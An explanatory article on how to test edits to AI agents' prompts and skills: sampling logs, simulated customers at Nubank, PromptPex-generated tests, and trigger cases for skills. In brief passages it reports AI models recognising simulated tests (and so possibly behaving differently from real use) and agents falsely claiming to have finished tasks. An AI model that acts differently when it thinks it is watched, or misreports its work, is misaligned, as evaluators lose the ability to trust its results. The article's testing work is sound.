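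### What past traffic does not contain

OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of a million has about a 90% chance, (1 − *p*)^*n*, of containing no instance of it. Attacks are also rare in ordinary traffic, so a suite needs separate cases for them.

Other requests are missing because of how the developer collects the logs. OpenAI's ChatGPT sample excluded enterprise customers, temporary chats and, for technical reasons, all conversations with attached files. A larger sample collected the same way would have the same gaps. The edit to the PDF skill described earlier failed only when a user attached last year's form, so any suite drawn from logs like these would have missed the error.

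Logs also can't show what users will ask for when a new feature is added. If the furniture shop adds a skill for planning kitchens, its logs will contain few requests for kitchen plans, because customers had no reason to think the agent could draw one. The developer has to write or simulate those cases. Users may also bring harder tasks to an agent once it improves, even if its features stay the same.

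A developer without logs could use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent logs, and were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time.

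WildChat is a much poorer substitute for an agent's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked separately at six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such conversations may help test the tone of a general assistant, but the furniture shop would learn little from them about how its agent handles a broken table.

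### Sampling logs on a small budget

A team that can run only a few hundred cases has to decide how to divide them among types of request. Suppose the shop's agent receives 40,000 messages a month, and the team can run 400 cases once under each prompt. The edit tells the agent not to discuss refunds until the customer has registered a return. A reply passes if it gives the correct next step under the shop's rules. A model sorts one month's messages into four types, and the team draws 100 at random from each.

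| Type of message | Share of traffic | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 60% | 2 | 3 | −1 point |
| Changes to an order | 25% | 4 | 2 | 2 points |
| Unwanted goods | 12% | 5 | 4 | 1 point |
| Damaged goods | 3% | 22 | 2 | 20 points |

*Made-up results, with 100 cases of each type*

In total, 33 cases got worse and 11 got better, so the pass rate on the suite fell by 5.5 points. Customers would see a much smaller drop, because damaged goods make up a quarter of the suite but only 3% of messages. Drawing a set number from each type is called *stratified sampling*, and estimating the overall effect requires weighting each type by its true share:

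0.60 × (−1) + 0.25 × 2 + 0.12 × 1 + 0.03 × 20 = 0.62 points

The 95% interval for the average change runs from a gain of 2.4 points to a loss of 3.6, which gives no clear reason to reject the edit. But among the damaged-goods cases, 22 of the 24 that changed got worse (p ≈ 0.00004, McNemar's test), which is a reason to reject it. The shop's rules allow an immediate refund for damaged goods, but the agent now tells these customers to register a return first. With 1,200 such messages a month, the edit would cause about 240 more wrong replies each month.

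If the team had drawn all 400 cases at random from all traffic, about 12 would have concerned damaged goods. Only two or three of those would have got worse, too few to stand out. The random sample would have measured the overall average slightly better, with a standard error of about 1.3 points instead of 1.5, because more of its cases would have come from the common types. As a compromise, the team could take at least 50 cases of each type and divide the rest in proportion to traffic. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest looking for rare failures by sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and correcting for this afterwards, but they leave this to future work.

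The team should also add past failures. Users report some of these, and a model can find others in the logs. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and found that these were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete some data. The macro deleted whole rows, and only the user's annoyed reply revealed the mistake. A test case made from this conversation should end with the request for the macro, because the faulty reply came next.

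Like results on other hand-picked cases, results on past failures should be reported separately and unweighted. Past failures also tend to favour the new version, because a case that the old version fails only half the time is collected when it happens to fail. Running both versions again corrects for this, but the collection still contains few cases that the old version handles well, and only those can get worse. The most useful past failures for regression testing are those that an earlier edit fixed, because the old version now passes them.

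The check on these cases should also look for errors other than the original one. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reran conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but made only slightly fewer factual errors overall.

### Consent, personal data and ageing

For the ChatGPT replays, OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It automatically removed account identifiers and identifying details, and published only overall rates. Each time a small team replays logged text, it usually sends that text to a model provider again, and perhaps to another company whose model judges the replies. The team needs to make sure its users have agreed to this. Users who refuse may make different requests from those who agree, and weighting by type of message may not correct for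 that.

Removing personal data can spoil a case. If the team blanks out the order number in a customer's message, the agent may ask for it under both versions, and the case no longer tests the edit. Replacing real details with invented ones works better, with the same invented name and number used in the message, the earlier replies and the order record. With a few hundred cases, a person can also check each one for personal details that the software missed.

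The sample also becomes outdated. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI's changes to the system prompt during those weeks may explain part of this variation. The researchers drew their histories from long periods, partly to allow for seasonal differences, but concluded that using only the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts. The variation also makes it risky to judge an edit by comparing failure rates in the weeks before and after its release, because users' requests may have changed too.

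The furniture shop could replace its sampled cases every few months, then run the old prompt on the new cases before testing the next edit. It should also recount the messages of each type. If a change of courier raised damaged goods from 3% to 10% of messages, and the other types shrank in proportion, the results in the table would give a weighted loss of 2.0 points instead of 0.6.

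## Nubank's simulated customers

A replayed conversation tests only the agent's next reply, because the customer's later messages respond to what the old version wrote. A second language model playing the customer can respond to whatever the new version writes, so the test can run to the end of the conversation. Nubank, a Brazilian bank with more than 100 million customers, uses such simulations to screen new versions of its customer-service agents before releasing them to real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its results with real conversations.

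Suppose the bank edits a prompt so that the agent confirms the delivery address before replacing a lost card. A replayed case may start after the old version has already ordered the card, so the new version can't ask. In a simulation, the new version asks, and the customer may answer that she has moved. The agent then has to update the address before ordering the card. If it fails to do so, the card goes to the old address, a mistake that logs from the old version are unlikely to contain because that version wasn't told to confirm the address.

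### How a simulated conversation runs

Nubank uses Snowglobe, a simulator made by Guardrails AI. The developer supplies a description of the agent and its tool definitions. Language models use these to infer what customers might want, what they might be like, what data they would have and how the tools relate to each other. Snowglobe then divides the conversations among request types and writing styles, and creates a persona with a goal and some starting data for each combination.

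The developer can also supply real conversations. Snowglobe extracts the types of request, the writing styles and how common each is. Nubank had 8,000 conversations from its Card Delivery agent, which helps customers track their new cards. It used half to configure the simulator and kept the other half for comparison. The real conversations shape the mix and style of the cases, but the simulated customer writes its own messages.

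The persona sends a first message and then responds to each of the agent's replies. The conversation ends when the persona reaches its goal, when the goal appears unreachable, or when the conversation hits a set limit, such as eight customer messages.

Tools that only look up general information, such as a search of the bank's help articles, can stay live. Tools that involve a customer's data or change something return synthetic answers, a practice developers call *mocking*. If the agent calls the tool that reissues a card, the model playing the customer writes a result in the real tool's format, and the bank sends no card. The simulator is meant to keep these answers consistent, so a delivery the agent looks up twice should have the same status unless something happened in between.

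Since one model plays both the customer and the tools, the customer could reveal something recorded only in the bank's systems, such as that the courier has returned the card. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) prevent this in their tests of a food-delivery company's support agent. A separate program holds the orders and changes them only in response to actions or the passage of time. The simulated customer sees only what a real one would. For example, the customer disputes a recorded delivery only after the agent or an on-screen message has mentioned it.

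A simulation also needs enough facts to work from. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers and tools at PayPal invented information more often as the researchers removed facts from the scenarios. With complete scenarios, the tools invented something in 1.33% of runs and the customers in 0.67%.

### How accurate the judges are

For Card Delivery, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, judges each trajectory by answering five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent mishandled a card replacement and whether its replies were concise. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) explains how Nubank built these judges. For each question, three analysts labelled between 90 and 888 real conversations, and the majority decided the correct answer. An automatic optimizer then revised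 the judges' prompts to bring their answers closer to the analysts'.

Four of the judges agreed with the analysts between 73% and 89% of the time on conversations held back from this process. The 89% comes from only 27 conversations, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 78% on them.

Judging errors make the difference between two versions look smaller. If a judge's accuracy *a* is the same for good and bad conversations and for both versions, the difference it measures is (2*a* − 1) times the true one. At 73% accuracy, a true 10-point rise in failures appears as 4.6 points, and detecting it takes more than four times as many conversations as with a perfect judge.

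### Simulated and real results

Alcobaça and colleagues compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four Card Delivery versions that Nubank had released. The same judges scored both sets. They also tried a plain simulator without Snowglobe's planning, in which one model was prompted to act as a customer and another to imitate the tools.

| Version | Main features | Real customers | Snowglobe | Plain simulator |
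|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.1, delivery lookups | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | GPT-4.1, card selection, no duplicate replacements | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | GPT-5.1, new prompt rules | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | GPT-5.2, address tools | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

*Average failure rate across the five judges*

Snowglobe correctly ranked version 4 best and version 2 worst, and put one of the six pairs of versions in the wrong order. The correlation between its scores and the real ones was 0.74. This is weak evidence because there were only four versions, and a random ranking would get at least five of the six pairs right one time in six. The plain simulator ranked the best version last, so a developer can't assume that any model told to act like a customer will give useful results.

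Snowglobe was less accurate about the size of the differences. Version 2 did 22.5 points worse than version 1 in simulation but only 2.9 points worse with real customers. Version 3 was 4.5 points better than version 1 with real customers, but the simulation did not show this improvement. A simulation this rough may catch a very bad edit, but it could easily miss a drop as small as the 3% one in Claude Code. The comparison gives little evidence about prompt edits alone, because the versions also differed in their models and tools.

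Agreement between judges also doesn't show that customers were happier. In CARE, the version that passed the most simulated cases (95.3%) had a customer satisfaction rate 3.1 points lower than the model it was meant to replace. A later version passed only 94.1% but roughly matched that model's satisfaction rate. When a model also checked the same conversations for mistakes, it found far fewer in the later version. These versions were retrained models, not prompt edits.

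### Two prompt revisions that scored worse

Card Management, the successor to Card Delivery, handles a wider range of requests. Nubank compared five versions, all using GPT-5.2, and had a model judge whether the agent transferred customers to a human unnecessarily.

| Version | Change | Unnecessary transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 22.4% |
| 2 | Version 1 with its prompt and tool-use rules revised by hand | 34.0% |
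| 3 | Version 1 with a different architecture | 28.8% |
| 4 | Version 3 with its prompt and tool-use rules revised by hand | 34.0% |
| 5 | Architecture of version 1, prompt revised using simulated examples | 16.0% |

Both manual revisions scored worse than the versions they started from. Alcobaça and colleagues don't give the number of conversations. If it was 250 per version, as for Card Delivery, version 2's rise over version 1 is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.004), but version 4's rise over version 3 could be (p ≈ 0.21). Version 5's improvement on version 1 would also miss the usual significance threshold (p ≈ 0.07). Version 5's score may also be inflated, because the developers used simulated conversations to revise its prompt and then tested it in simulation.

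Nubank then ran a live test of the new agent, Card Management, against the old one, Card Delivery. Card Management raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human by 4.9 percentage points, and the net promoter score (the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not) by 36.7 points. These results show that the new agent was better than the old one, but not that version 5 was better than version 1 or that the manual revisions would have done harm.

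The single question about transfers is also a risky check, because an agent that never transferred anyone would score perfectly even if it left customers stuck. Jiang and colleagues saw the opposite failure in a retrained model that immediately handed conversations to a human. It had one of the lowest rates of mistakes (1.9%) because it made few decisions, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

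Nubank keeps separate version histories for the parts of a prompt, and Gupta and colleagues argue that a fix to one step doesn't require retesting the whole prompt. But the length limit in Claude Code did harm in combination with other lines in the prompt, which is a reason to run the full suite anyway.

Nubank also used simulation to choose a set of alternatives to GPT-5.2 that was cheaper to explore, made up of models whose weights anyone can download. It tested 29 configurations in more than 16,000 conversations, varying the model, its reasoning setting and its numerical precision. The tests exposed a server set-up that could not interpret the model's tool calls. The chosen model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, initially failed the check on looking up information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. The developers improved its prompt before the live test. In that test, the model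 raised the share of sessions completed without a human by 8.8 points, with no clear change in the promoter score.

### Why the inputs diverge

Both versions can start with the same customer, but from the second message on, the customer responds to different replies. Suppose a customer writes that her card hasn't arrived. The old version reports the delivery status, and she complains about the delay. The new version asks which card she means, and she names one. The two conversations may then call for different tools and rules. If the new version fails, the edit may have caused it, or the customer may by chance have made the conversation harder to handle.

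Jiang and colleagues accept this divergence as part of what they are testing. Each of their 559 cases fixes the customer's situation and goal, the state of the orders, the company's policy and the conditions for passing, but not the dialogue. Different conversations can pass because the conditions cover only required steps, forbidden actions and the final state of the order. The researchers then compare results case by case.

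Nubank keeps the simulator's settings fixed and compares each new version's conversations with the same set from the old version. Alcobaça and colleagues describe comparing overall failure rates, not results for matched personas. Giving both versions the same personas, goals and account data would allow a case-by-case comparison, which is less noisy.

Even a matched case may not reach the situation it was written for. In CARE's example of a disputed delivery, if the agent doesn't look up the order, it doesn't tell the customer that the order is marked as delivered, so the customer never disputes it. Jiang and colleagues therefore count the situations that a run reached, not those they planned. A developer should do this separately for each version. If 20 cases concern disputed deliveries but the new version reaches the dispute in only 8, only those 8 test how it handles disputes.

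Chuang and colleagues run each scenario ten times, which helps distinguish a real regression from a single conversation that happened to go badly. Nubank measured a standard deviation of 2.2 points across six runs of the suite on one Card Management configuration. At that level of noise, the difference between two versions would need to be about 6 points to be statistically significant if each version is run once, or about 2.5 points if each is run six times.

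Later inputs can still differ between versions, even with matching and repetition. To find out which reply caused a failure, the developer can save the conversation just before the versions diverge and run the next turn with both versions.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Nubank's simulated customers write much more than its real ones, with a median of 111 words and six messages per conversation compared with 19 words and three messages. About a quarter of real customers send only one message, while a quarter of simulated conversations reach the eight-message limit. Customers who explain everything will do little to test an edit that helps the agent handle short, vague requests. An edit that makes the agent ask an extra question could push more conversations to the limit and appear to leave more requests unresolved. Even so, when Nubank's specialists read 50 simulated conversations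 mixed with 50 real ones, they mistook 15 of the simulated ones for real.

Other simulators behave in similar ways. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing customers in the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers tended to be more polite, give more information up front and complain less about mistakes. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. In a small experiment, prompting a simulator to act more like a person made it less realistic overall.

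Some of this bias cancels out in a comparison because both versions face the same simulated customers. It doesn't cancel when the edit affects how the agent handles behaviour that the simulator gets wrong. For example, if the simulated customers are all patient, the suite won't reveal that an edit made the agent worse at calming angry ones.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, also found that changing only the model playing the customer moved the agent's success rate within a range of 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer should therefore use the same customer model to test both versions, and could repeat an important comparison with a different one. The simulations also predicted success less accurately for speakers of African American English than for speakers of standard American English, so they may miss regressions that affect only some customers.

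A simulated customer who accepts bad work can hide a regression. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users, including this one. Three existing sets of quality measures detected only five or six of the ten, and their combined scores rated the users who accepted bad work above normal ones. A more direct way to test a simulated customer is to run it with an agent version that has an obvious fault and see whether the failure rate rises.

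The agent's model may also recognise the simulation and behave differently. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed four models pairs of transcripts, each with one from an ordinary simulated safety test and one from real use. The models judged the simulated transcript more realistic in only 1 to 14% of pairs. Customer-service simulations may be harder to spot than safety tests, but Nubank did not measure this.

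### What mocked tools leave untested

Alcobaça and colleagues note that mocked tools leave the bank's real systems untested, including their speed, the data they store and the side effects of an action. Suppose an edit makes the agent repeat a card request whenever a tool is slow. A mocked tool that answers quickly never triggers the repeat, but the real one might, and the customer could get two cards. Gupta and colleagues recommend building tools so that a repeated request has no further effect, but a simulation with mocked tools can't test whether that protection works.

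CARE's program covers more of this, because it applies a repeated request only once and has a simulated clock for events such as a refund review. But its rules may differ from the real system's, and Jiang and colleagues have not yet measured how closely their simulation matches real conversations.

Mocked tools also need maintenance. If the bank adds a required field to the real card-replacement tool but not to the mocked one, both versions of the agent can pass in simulation and fail with customers. Most of Nubank's engineering work went into connecting the simulator to its systems, and the tool definitions, examples and login arrangements need continual updates.

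Once this is in place, 100 conversations take less than ten minutes. Nubank uses these conversations to reject clearly worse versions and leaves small or unclear differences to live tests. In the Card Delivery tests that Gupta and colleagues describe, each new version started with 1% of traffic.

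## PromptPex: test inputs written from the prompt's own text

A developer without logs or simulated users can generate test cases from the prompt itself. PromptPex, a tool from Microsoft Research, uses language models to list the rules in a prompt and write test inputs for each rule. Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues describe the tool in *PromptPex* (2025) and evaluate it on 22 prompts. They intend the tests partly for checking later edits to the prompt.

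Microsoft's *Automated Test Generation* explains that PromptPex treats a prompt as a function that takes one piece of text and returns one output, with no tools, retrieved documents or earlier messages. This fits a prompt that sorts messages inside a larger program better than it fits an agent. Microsoft applies the same idea to agents in Agent-Pex, which extracts rules from an agent's prompt and trajectories. A developer could work from a skill's SKILL.md in the same way, or use the skill's description to generate requests that should trigger it.

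### From the prompt to the test inputs

Suppose the furniture shop sorts incoming messages with this prompt:

> Read the customer's message and return the team that should answer it: Delivery, Returns or Repairs. If the message concerns more than one team, return the team for the customer's first question. If the message mentions an injury, return Safety. Return only the team's name.

PromptPex first has a model write an *input specification*, a short list of what counts as valid input. Here it might define the input as a customer's message in ordinary language. Inputs that have special instructions in the prompt, such as messages about an injury, still count as valid.

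A model then extracts the *output rules*. For this prompt, the output must be one of four team names and nothing else. The sentences about injuries and first questions are harder to turn into rules, because PromptPex is designed to produce rules that a judge can check from the output alone, and it instructs the model to leave out how the output depends on the input. But the rules extracted from the paper's main example, a prompt that labels a word's part of speech, do include conditions, such as returning "Unknown" when no label fits. The developer should therefore read the extracted rules and add any missing conditions, which PromptPex allows.

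Next, a model writes the opposite of each rule, called an *inverse rule*. The opposite of "only the team's name" might be "the team's name and an explanation". The inverse rule helps the test generator produce inputs that could cause the model to make a mistake, such as a customer's question about which team handles her problem and why. In the part-of-speech example, an inverse rule led to a test on the word "Play", which can be a noun or a verb.

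The generator writes a set number of inputs for each rule and inverse rule, and gives a reason for each input. With three inputs apiece, the shop's four rules and their inverses give 24 cases. Since each case belongs to a rule, the developer can also see which instructions the suite targets.

PromptPex tells the generator to stay within the input specification, and a model can check each input against it afterwards. Sharma and colleagues focus on valid inputs because the program around a prompt often rejects bad input before the model receives it. The specification therefore decides which boundary cases enter the suite:

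| Message | What it tests | Valid input? | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my table? Also, the chair has a broken leg." | Two requests at once | Yes | Delivery |
| "Das Tischbein ist gebrochen." (The table leg is broken.) | Another language | Yes, unless the specification requires English | Repairs |
| "My son cut his hand on the drawer, but he's fine. When does the new one arrive?" | An injury mentioned in passing | Yes | Safety |
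| (empty) | A photo sent without text | Probably not | Undefined |

*Made-up boundary cases for the shop's prompt*

Sharma and colleagues treat an empty string as an invalid input for the part-of-speech prompt. But if the shop's contact form accepts a photo without text, empty messages are normal, and the developer has to add them to the specification. The extracted specification can also be wrong. One of the 22 prompts turns a user's description into an English prompt for an image generator, and the extractor required the input to be in English too. A check against that specification would reject valid tests in other languages.

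### What the judge checks

PromptPex runs the tests and gives a judge model the prompt and each output, but not the input. If the shop's prompt produces "Delivery" for the message about the cut hand, the judge passes it, because "Delivery" is an allowed name. The judge can catch an added explanation or an invented team, but not a message sent to the wrong team.

Comparing two versions of the prompt on the same inputs can reveal more. The developer runs every case under both versions and reads the ones where the team name differs.

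PromptPex can also have a model write the expected outputs. GitHub's *Models CLI now auto-generates test cases and an evaluator* (2025) describes this option in a version of PromptPex built into GitHub's command-line tool. But if the model writes the expected outputs by following the new prompt, they will repeat that prompt's mistakes.

### How the tests compared with a simpler generator

The 22 prompts came from public sources and covered tasks such as classifying news, extracting names and rewriting sentences. For the baseline, Sharma and colleagues gave a model each prompt and asked for valid, diverse tests, including boundary and edge cases, without first extracting any rules. They refined the baseline's instructions several times to make the comparison fair. They then ran both sets of tests on four models, from the very small Llama 3.2 1B to OpenAI's gpt-oss.

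PromptPex's tests triggered more invalid outputs than the baseline's across all four models. Sharma and colleagues chart the rates for each prompt and describe the advantage as consistent. PromptPex's inputs were also more ambiguous. For the news classifier, PromptPex generated a headline about Google's progress in quantum computing that could fit both business and technology, while the baseline generated no ambiguous headlines.

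A test that provokes more invalid outputs is not necessarily better for checking edits, because a case that fails under both versions of the prompt gives little information about the edit. PromptPex's evaluation compared models, not edits. Its judge and test generator were both OpenAI models, so they may miss the same problems.

On average, 89% of the extracted rules had support in the prompt. Some of the others filled gaps, such as a rule that the news classifier must output only the category's name, a requirement missing from its prompt. These rules can show a developer where a prompt is unclear, but as checks they would fail outputs that the prompt allows.

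Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the extracted rules captured everything important in the prompts. They replaced each prompt with a summary of its task plus the rules, then compared how often the original and the replacement broke the original's rules on the baseline tests. The agreement was 96.8% by cosine similarity, which ignores the overall failure rate, so a replacement that failed exactly twice as often on every model would still score 100%.

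### Rules from the old prompt, the new one or both

Suppose the developer shortens the prompt by deleting the sentence about injuries. PromptPex then derives three rules and 18 cases from the new text, and none of the cases is aimed at injuries. Even if one happened to mention an injury, a judge reading the new prompt would accept any of the three remaining teams.

Adding the old text gives six more cases, all about injuries. One might be "A shelf fell on my foot. Can I send it back?" The old version labels this Safety and the new one labels it Returns, so the developer can see what the deletion did. The change is intended if another program now screens messages for injuries, but it is a regression if the developer only wanted a shorter prompt.

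Some deletions change nothing, because models often do what is wanted without being told. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on prompts that left out requirements taken from developers' own prompts. The models still met 65.2% of these requirements almost every time. But across all the requirements in the study, they met only 22.9% of the conditional ones that consistently, and the injury sentence is conditional. The shop's new version is even less likely to meet the injury requirement, since its prompt no longer mentions a Safety team.

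An added sentence creates the opposite problem. If the next edit tells the model to return Translation for messages that aren't in English, only the new text gives a reason to test such messages. A rewritten sentence removes one instruction and adds another, so testing it requires rules from both versions.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could remove tests whose rules have become obsolete. In a regression suite, the developer should first run these tests once under both versions of the prompt, because a rule also becomes obsolete when someone deletes it by accident.

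The generator can also use the edit itself. *DiffTestGen (2026)*, a method for code, gives a model the change and asks for tests that expose differences in behaviour. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that used only the old code with methods that also used the change. Those using only the old code produced at least one test that passed on the old code and failed on the new for 1.6% and 3.6% of changes, compared with 4.0% and 7.9% for those that also used the change.

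The method that reached 7.9% had a model infer the purpose of the change and list ways it could go wrong. For each risk, the model then wrote a faulty version of the old code and tests to distinguish it from the original. A developer could also have a model write several bad versions of a prompt edit and keep the inputs that make those versions behave differently from the old prompt.

Most of the differences that such tests find may be intended. When Meta's researchers contacted 41 engineers about the most suspicious ones, 8 confirmed a bug. In *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, Pradel (2025) used a model to compare each difference with the stated purpose of the change. The method found 19 regressions in widely used Python projects, but only 58% of the differences it flagged as unintended actually were, and it missed 40% of the unintended ones. For a prompt edit, a model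 could help decide which differences to read first, but the developer shouldn't rely on it to rule out the rest.

### Generated tests that accept a fault

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measures how often generated tests treat a fault in new code as correct behaviour, using 145 past changes to the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. Its results concern code rather than prompts.

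The researchers inserted small faults into the changed code, such as an altered comparison or constant. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model could detect when shown the correct and faulty versions. For each fault, they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code, the faulty new code and the diff, but never the correct new code. The model wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make the test pass on the faulty code. The researchers then ran each test on the faulty and correct new code.

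| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on faulty code, passes on correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on faulty code, fails on correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Only 2.4 to 4.8% of the tests revealed the fault, while 8.4 to 16.9% asserted the faulty behavior as correct. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error. The generated test required that error, so it would fail once someone fixed the code.

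An ordinary test generator discards tests that fail on the code it was given, so it would have kept none of the revealing tests. The researchers kept them to measure how often such tests occurred.

The model had the old code throughout, so giving a generator both versions isn't enough if it treats the new one as correct. In 99.8% of the comparable cases where a test required faulty behaviour, that behaviour did not exist before the change. Running those tests on the old code would therefore have shown a difference, but intended changes also show one.

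The same danger applies to prompts when the expected answers come from the new version. Suppose an edit mistakenly tells the shop's model to label messages about injuries as Returns. A test generated from the new text will have Returns as its expected answer, so it will fail when someone corrects the prompt. The injury message is still a good test input, so the developer can keep it and replace the expected answer.

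The percentages don't apply to PromptPex, because they depend on artificial faults in Python code and on the rule that a test should pass on the new version. PromptPex has no such rule, so a test based on the prompt's text can still fail and reveal a problem when the new prompt is correct but the model doesn't follow it. If the text itself is wrong, PromptPex has nothing else to compare it with. A test generator for code can sometimes use separate documentation, but a prompt is both the instructions the model follows and the description of what it should do.

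### Needs that the text never mentions

A generator working from the prompt's text cannot deliberately test a need that neither the old nor the new version mentions. For example, neither version of the PDF skill mentioned last year's forms, so nothing in the text would have led a generator to attach one.

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) shows how much this can matter for code. In the experiment, models wrote small Python functions from short requests that left out some edge cases, and 30 of the 48 drafts in the main comparison were faulty. Tests based on a full list of rules caught all 30, but tests based on the same list without the rules about invalid input caught only 6.

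Without the list of rules, a model told to test invalid inputs and edge cases caught 18 of the 30. A model that first divided the request into separate behaviours and wrote a test for each caught only 2. PromptPex divides a prompt's text in a similar way, and dividing the text can't supply a rule that it leaves out.

Asking for edge cases also led the model to invent requirements. On three other tasks, its tests rejected correct code in 33% of checks. Invented requirements matter less when comparing two prompts, because the developer can keep the inputs, ignore the expected answers and judge any difference in the outputs by hand.

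To find requirements that a prompt might leave out, Yang and colleagues had a model extract requirements from other people's prompts for the same task, list ways the task could go wrong, and look for mistakes in actual outputs. Three people then picked out the important ones. For a travel adviser, these included reminding users about visas. Unstated requirements need testing after an edit even if the edit doesn't concern them. When Yang and colleagues varied which other requirements a prompt contained, success on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much as success on stated ones.

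Adding every requirement to the prompt can make the model worse at following them. Models met requirements 98.7% of the time when the prompt stated only one, but GPT-4o, an older model, met them only 85.0% of the time when it stated 19. Newer models may do better, but the developer can avoid the problem by keeping the extra requirements in a separate list and adding them to PromptPex's rules. For example, the shop's list might include a rule that when an employee forwards a customer's email, the team is chosen based on the customer's words, not the employee's note above them. PromptPex can then write forwarded emails for the suite, although neither version of the prompt mentions them.

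## Requests that should and should not trigger a skill

In a PromptPex test, the model always receives the prompt being tested, but an agent loads a skill only if the skill's description seems to fit the request. An edit to the description can therefore make the agent skip the skill when it is needed or load it for unrelated requests, even if the skill's instructions stay the same.

### Two kinds of case

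A skill needs *trigger cases*, which test whether the agent loads it for a given request, and *output cases*, which test what the agent does after loading it. The testing tool described in agent-exam's *Trigger evals* runs the two kinds separately. In a trigger case, it stops the agent as soon as the agent loads a skill, so a run takes one short turn. An output case has to run until the agent finishes the task, with the task's files and tools.

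Testing whether a skill loads separately from whether its instructions work also makes failures easier to trace. If the agent fills in a PDF form badly, the skill's instructions may be wrong, or the agent may never have loaded them. Agents often fail to load skills. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) gave agents 83 skills for finding faults in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). Agents loaded a skill in anywhere from none to all of the 40 audits, depending mainly on the model. If a developer compares two versions of a skill's instructions on an agent that never loads the skill, the results will differ only by noise and the edit will look harmless.

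In cases that test a skill's output, the developer can name the skill in the request so that the agent almost certainly loads it. If the request doesn't name the skill, the check should record whether it loaded, as Promptfoo's *Test Agent Skills* recommends, because an agent can produce a good answer without it. Even when the skill loads, each case tests only some of its instructions.

An edit below the header needs only output cases. An edit to the description needs trigger cases and a few output cases, because the agent still sees the description while it works. For skills meant to be loaded only by other skills, agent-exam recommends leaving out requests that should trigger the skill and keeping, at most, some that should not trigger it.

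### Twenty requests for one description

The guide to descriptions on the Agent Skills site recommends about 20 trigger cases, with 8 to 10 requests that should trigger the skill and 8 to 10 that should not. The requests that should trigger it vary in four ways:

- **Phrasing:** some are formal and others casual, with abbreviations or typing errors.
- **Explicitness:** some name the subject, such as a CSV file (a table stored as plain text), and others only describe what the user needs.
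- **Detail:** some are a few words long, and others include file paths, column names and background.
- **Complexity:** some ask for one step, and others bury the relevant step in a longer task.

The most useful requests that should trigger a skill are those where the skill would help but the connection isn't obvious, because almost any skill description would trigger on the obvious ones. Very simple requests make poor test cases because an agent may handle them without the skill. For example, it may read a PDF with its basic tools even when a PDF skill's description fits perfectly.

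For the other half, the guide recommends *near-misses*, requests that are close to the skill's subject but should not trigger it. If a skill analyses CSV files, a request for a Fibonacci function tests nothing, because no plausible description of the skill would make it trigger on that request. A request for a script that copies each row of a CSV file into a database is a much better test.

Each request runs three times. The *trigger rate* is the share of runs in which the agent loads the skill. A request that should trigger the skill passes if its rate is above 0.5, and a request that should not trigger it passes if its rate is below 0.5.

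Developers tend to write too few near-misses, which are requests that resemble a skill's purpose but should not trigger it. *Practical Guide to Evaluating and Testing Agent Skills* (2026) describes 17 test cases for a skill about Google's Gemini API. Only two of the requests should not have triggered the skill, and one of those asked for a bar chart, which has little to do with Gemini. Rewriting the skill's description around what users want, rather than in API terms, fixed 5 of 7 failures. A suite like this can show that a new description triggers the skill on more of the right requests, but it can barely test whether the description also triggers the skill on the wrong ones.

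OpenAI's Codex team proposed another way to divide the requests, into four types. They fit the CSV skill like this:

| Type | Example request | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Use the csv-analysis skill on sales.csv" | Whether calling the skill by name still works |
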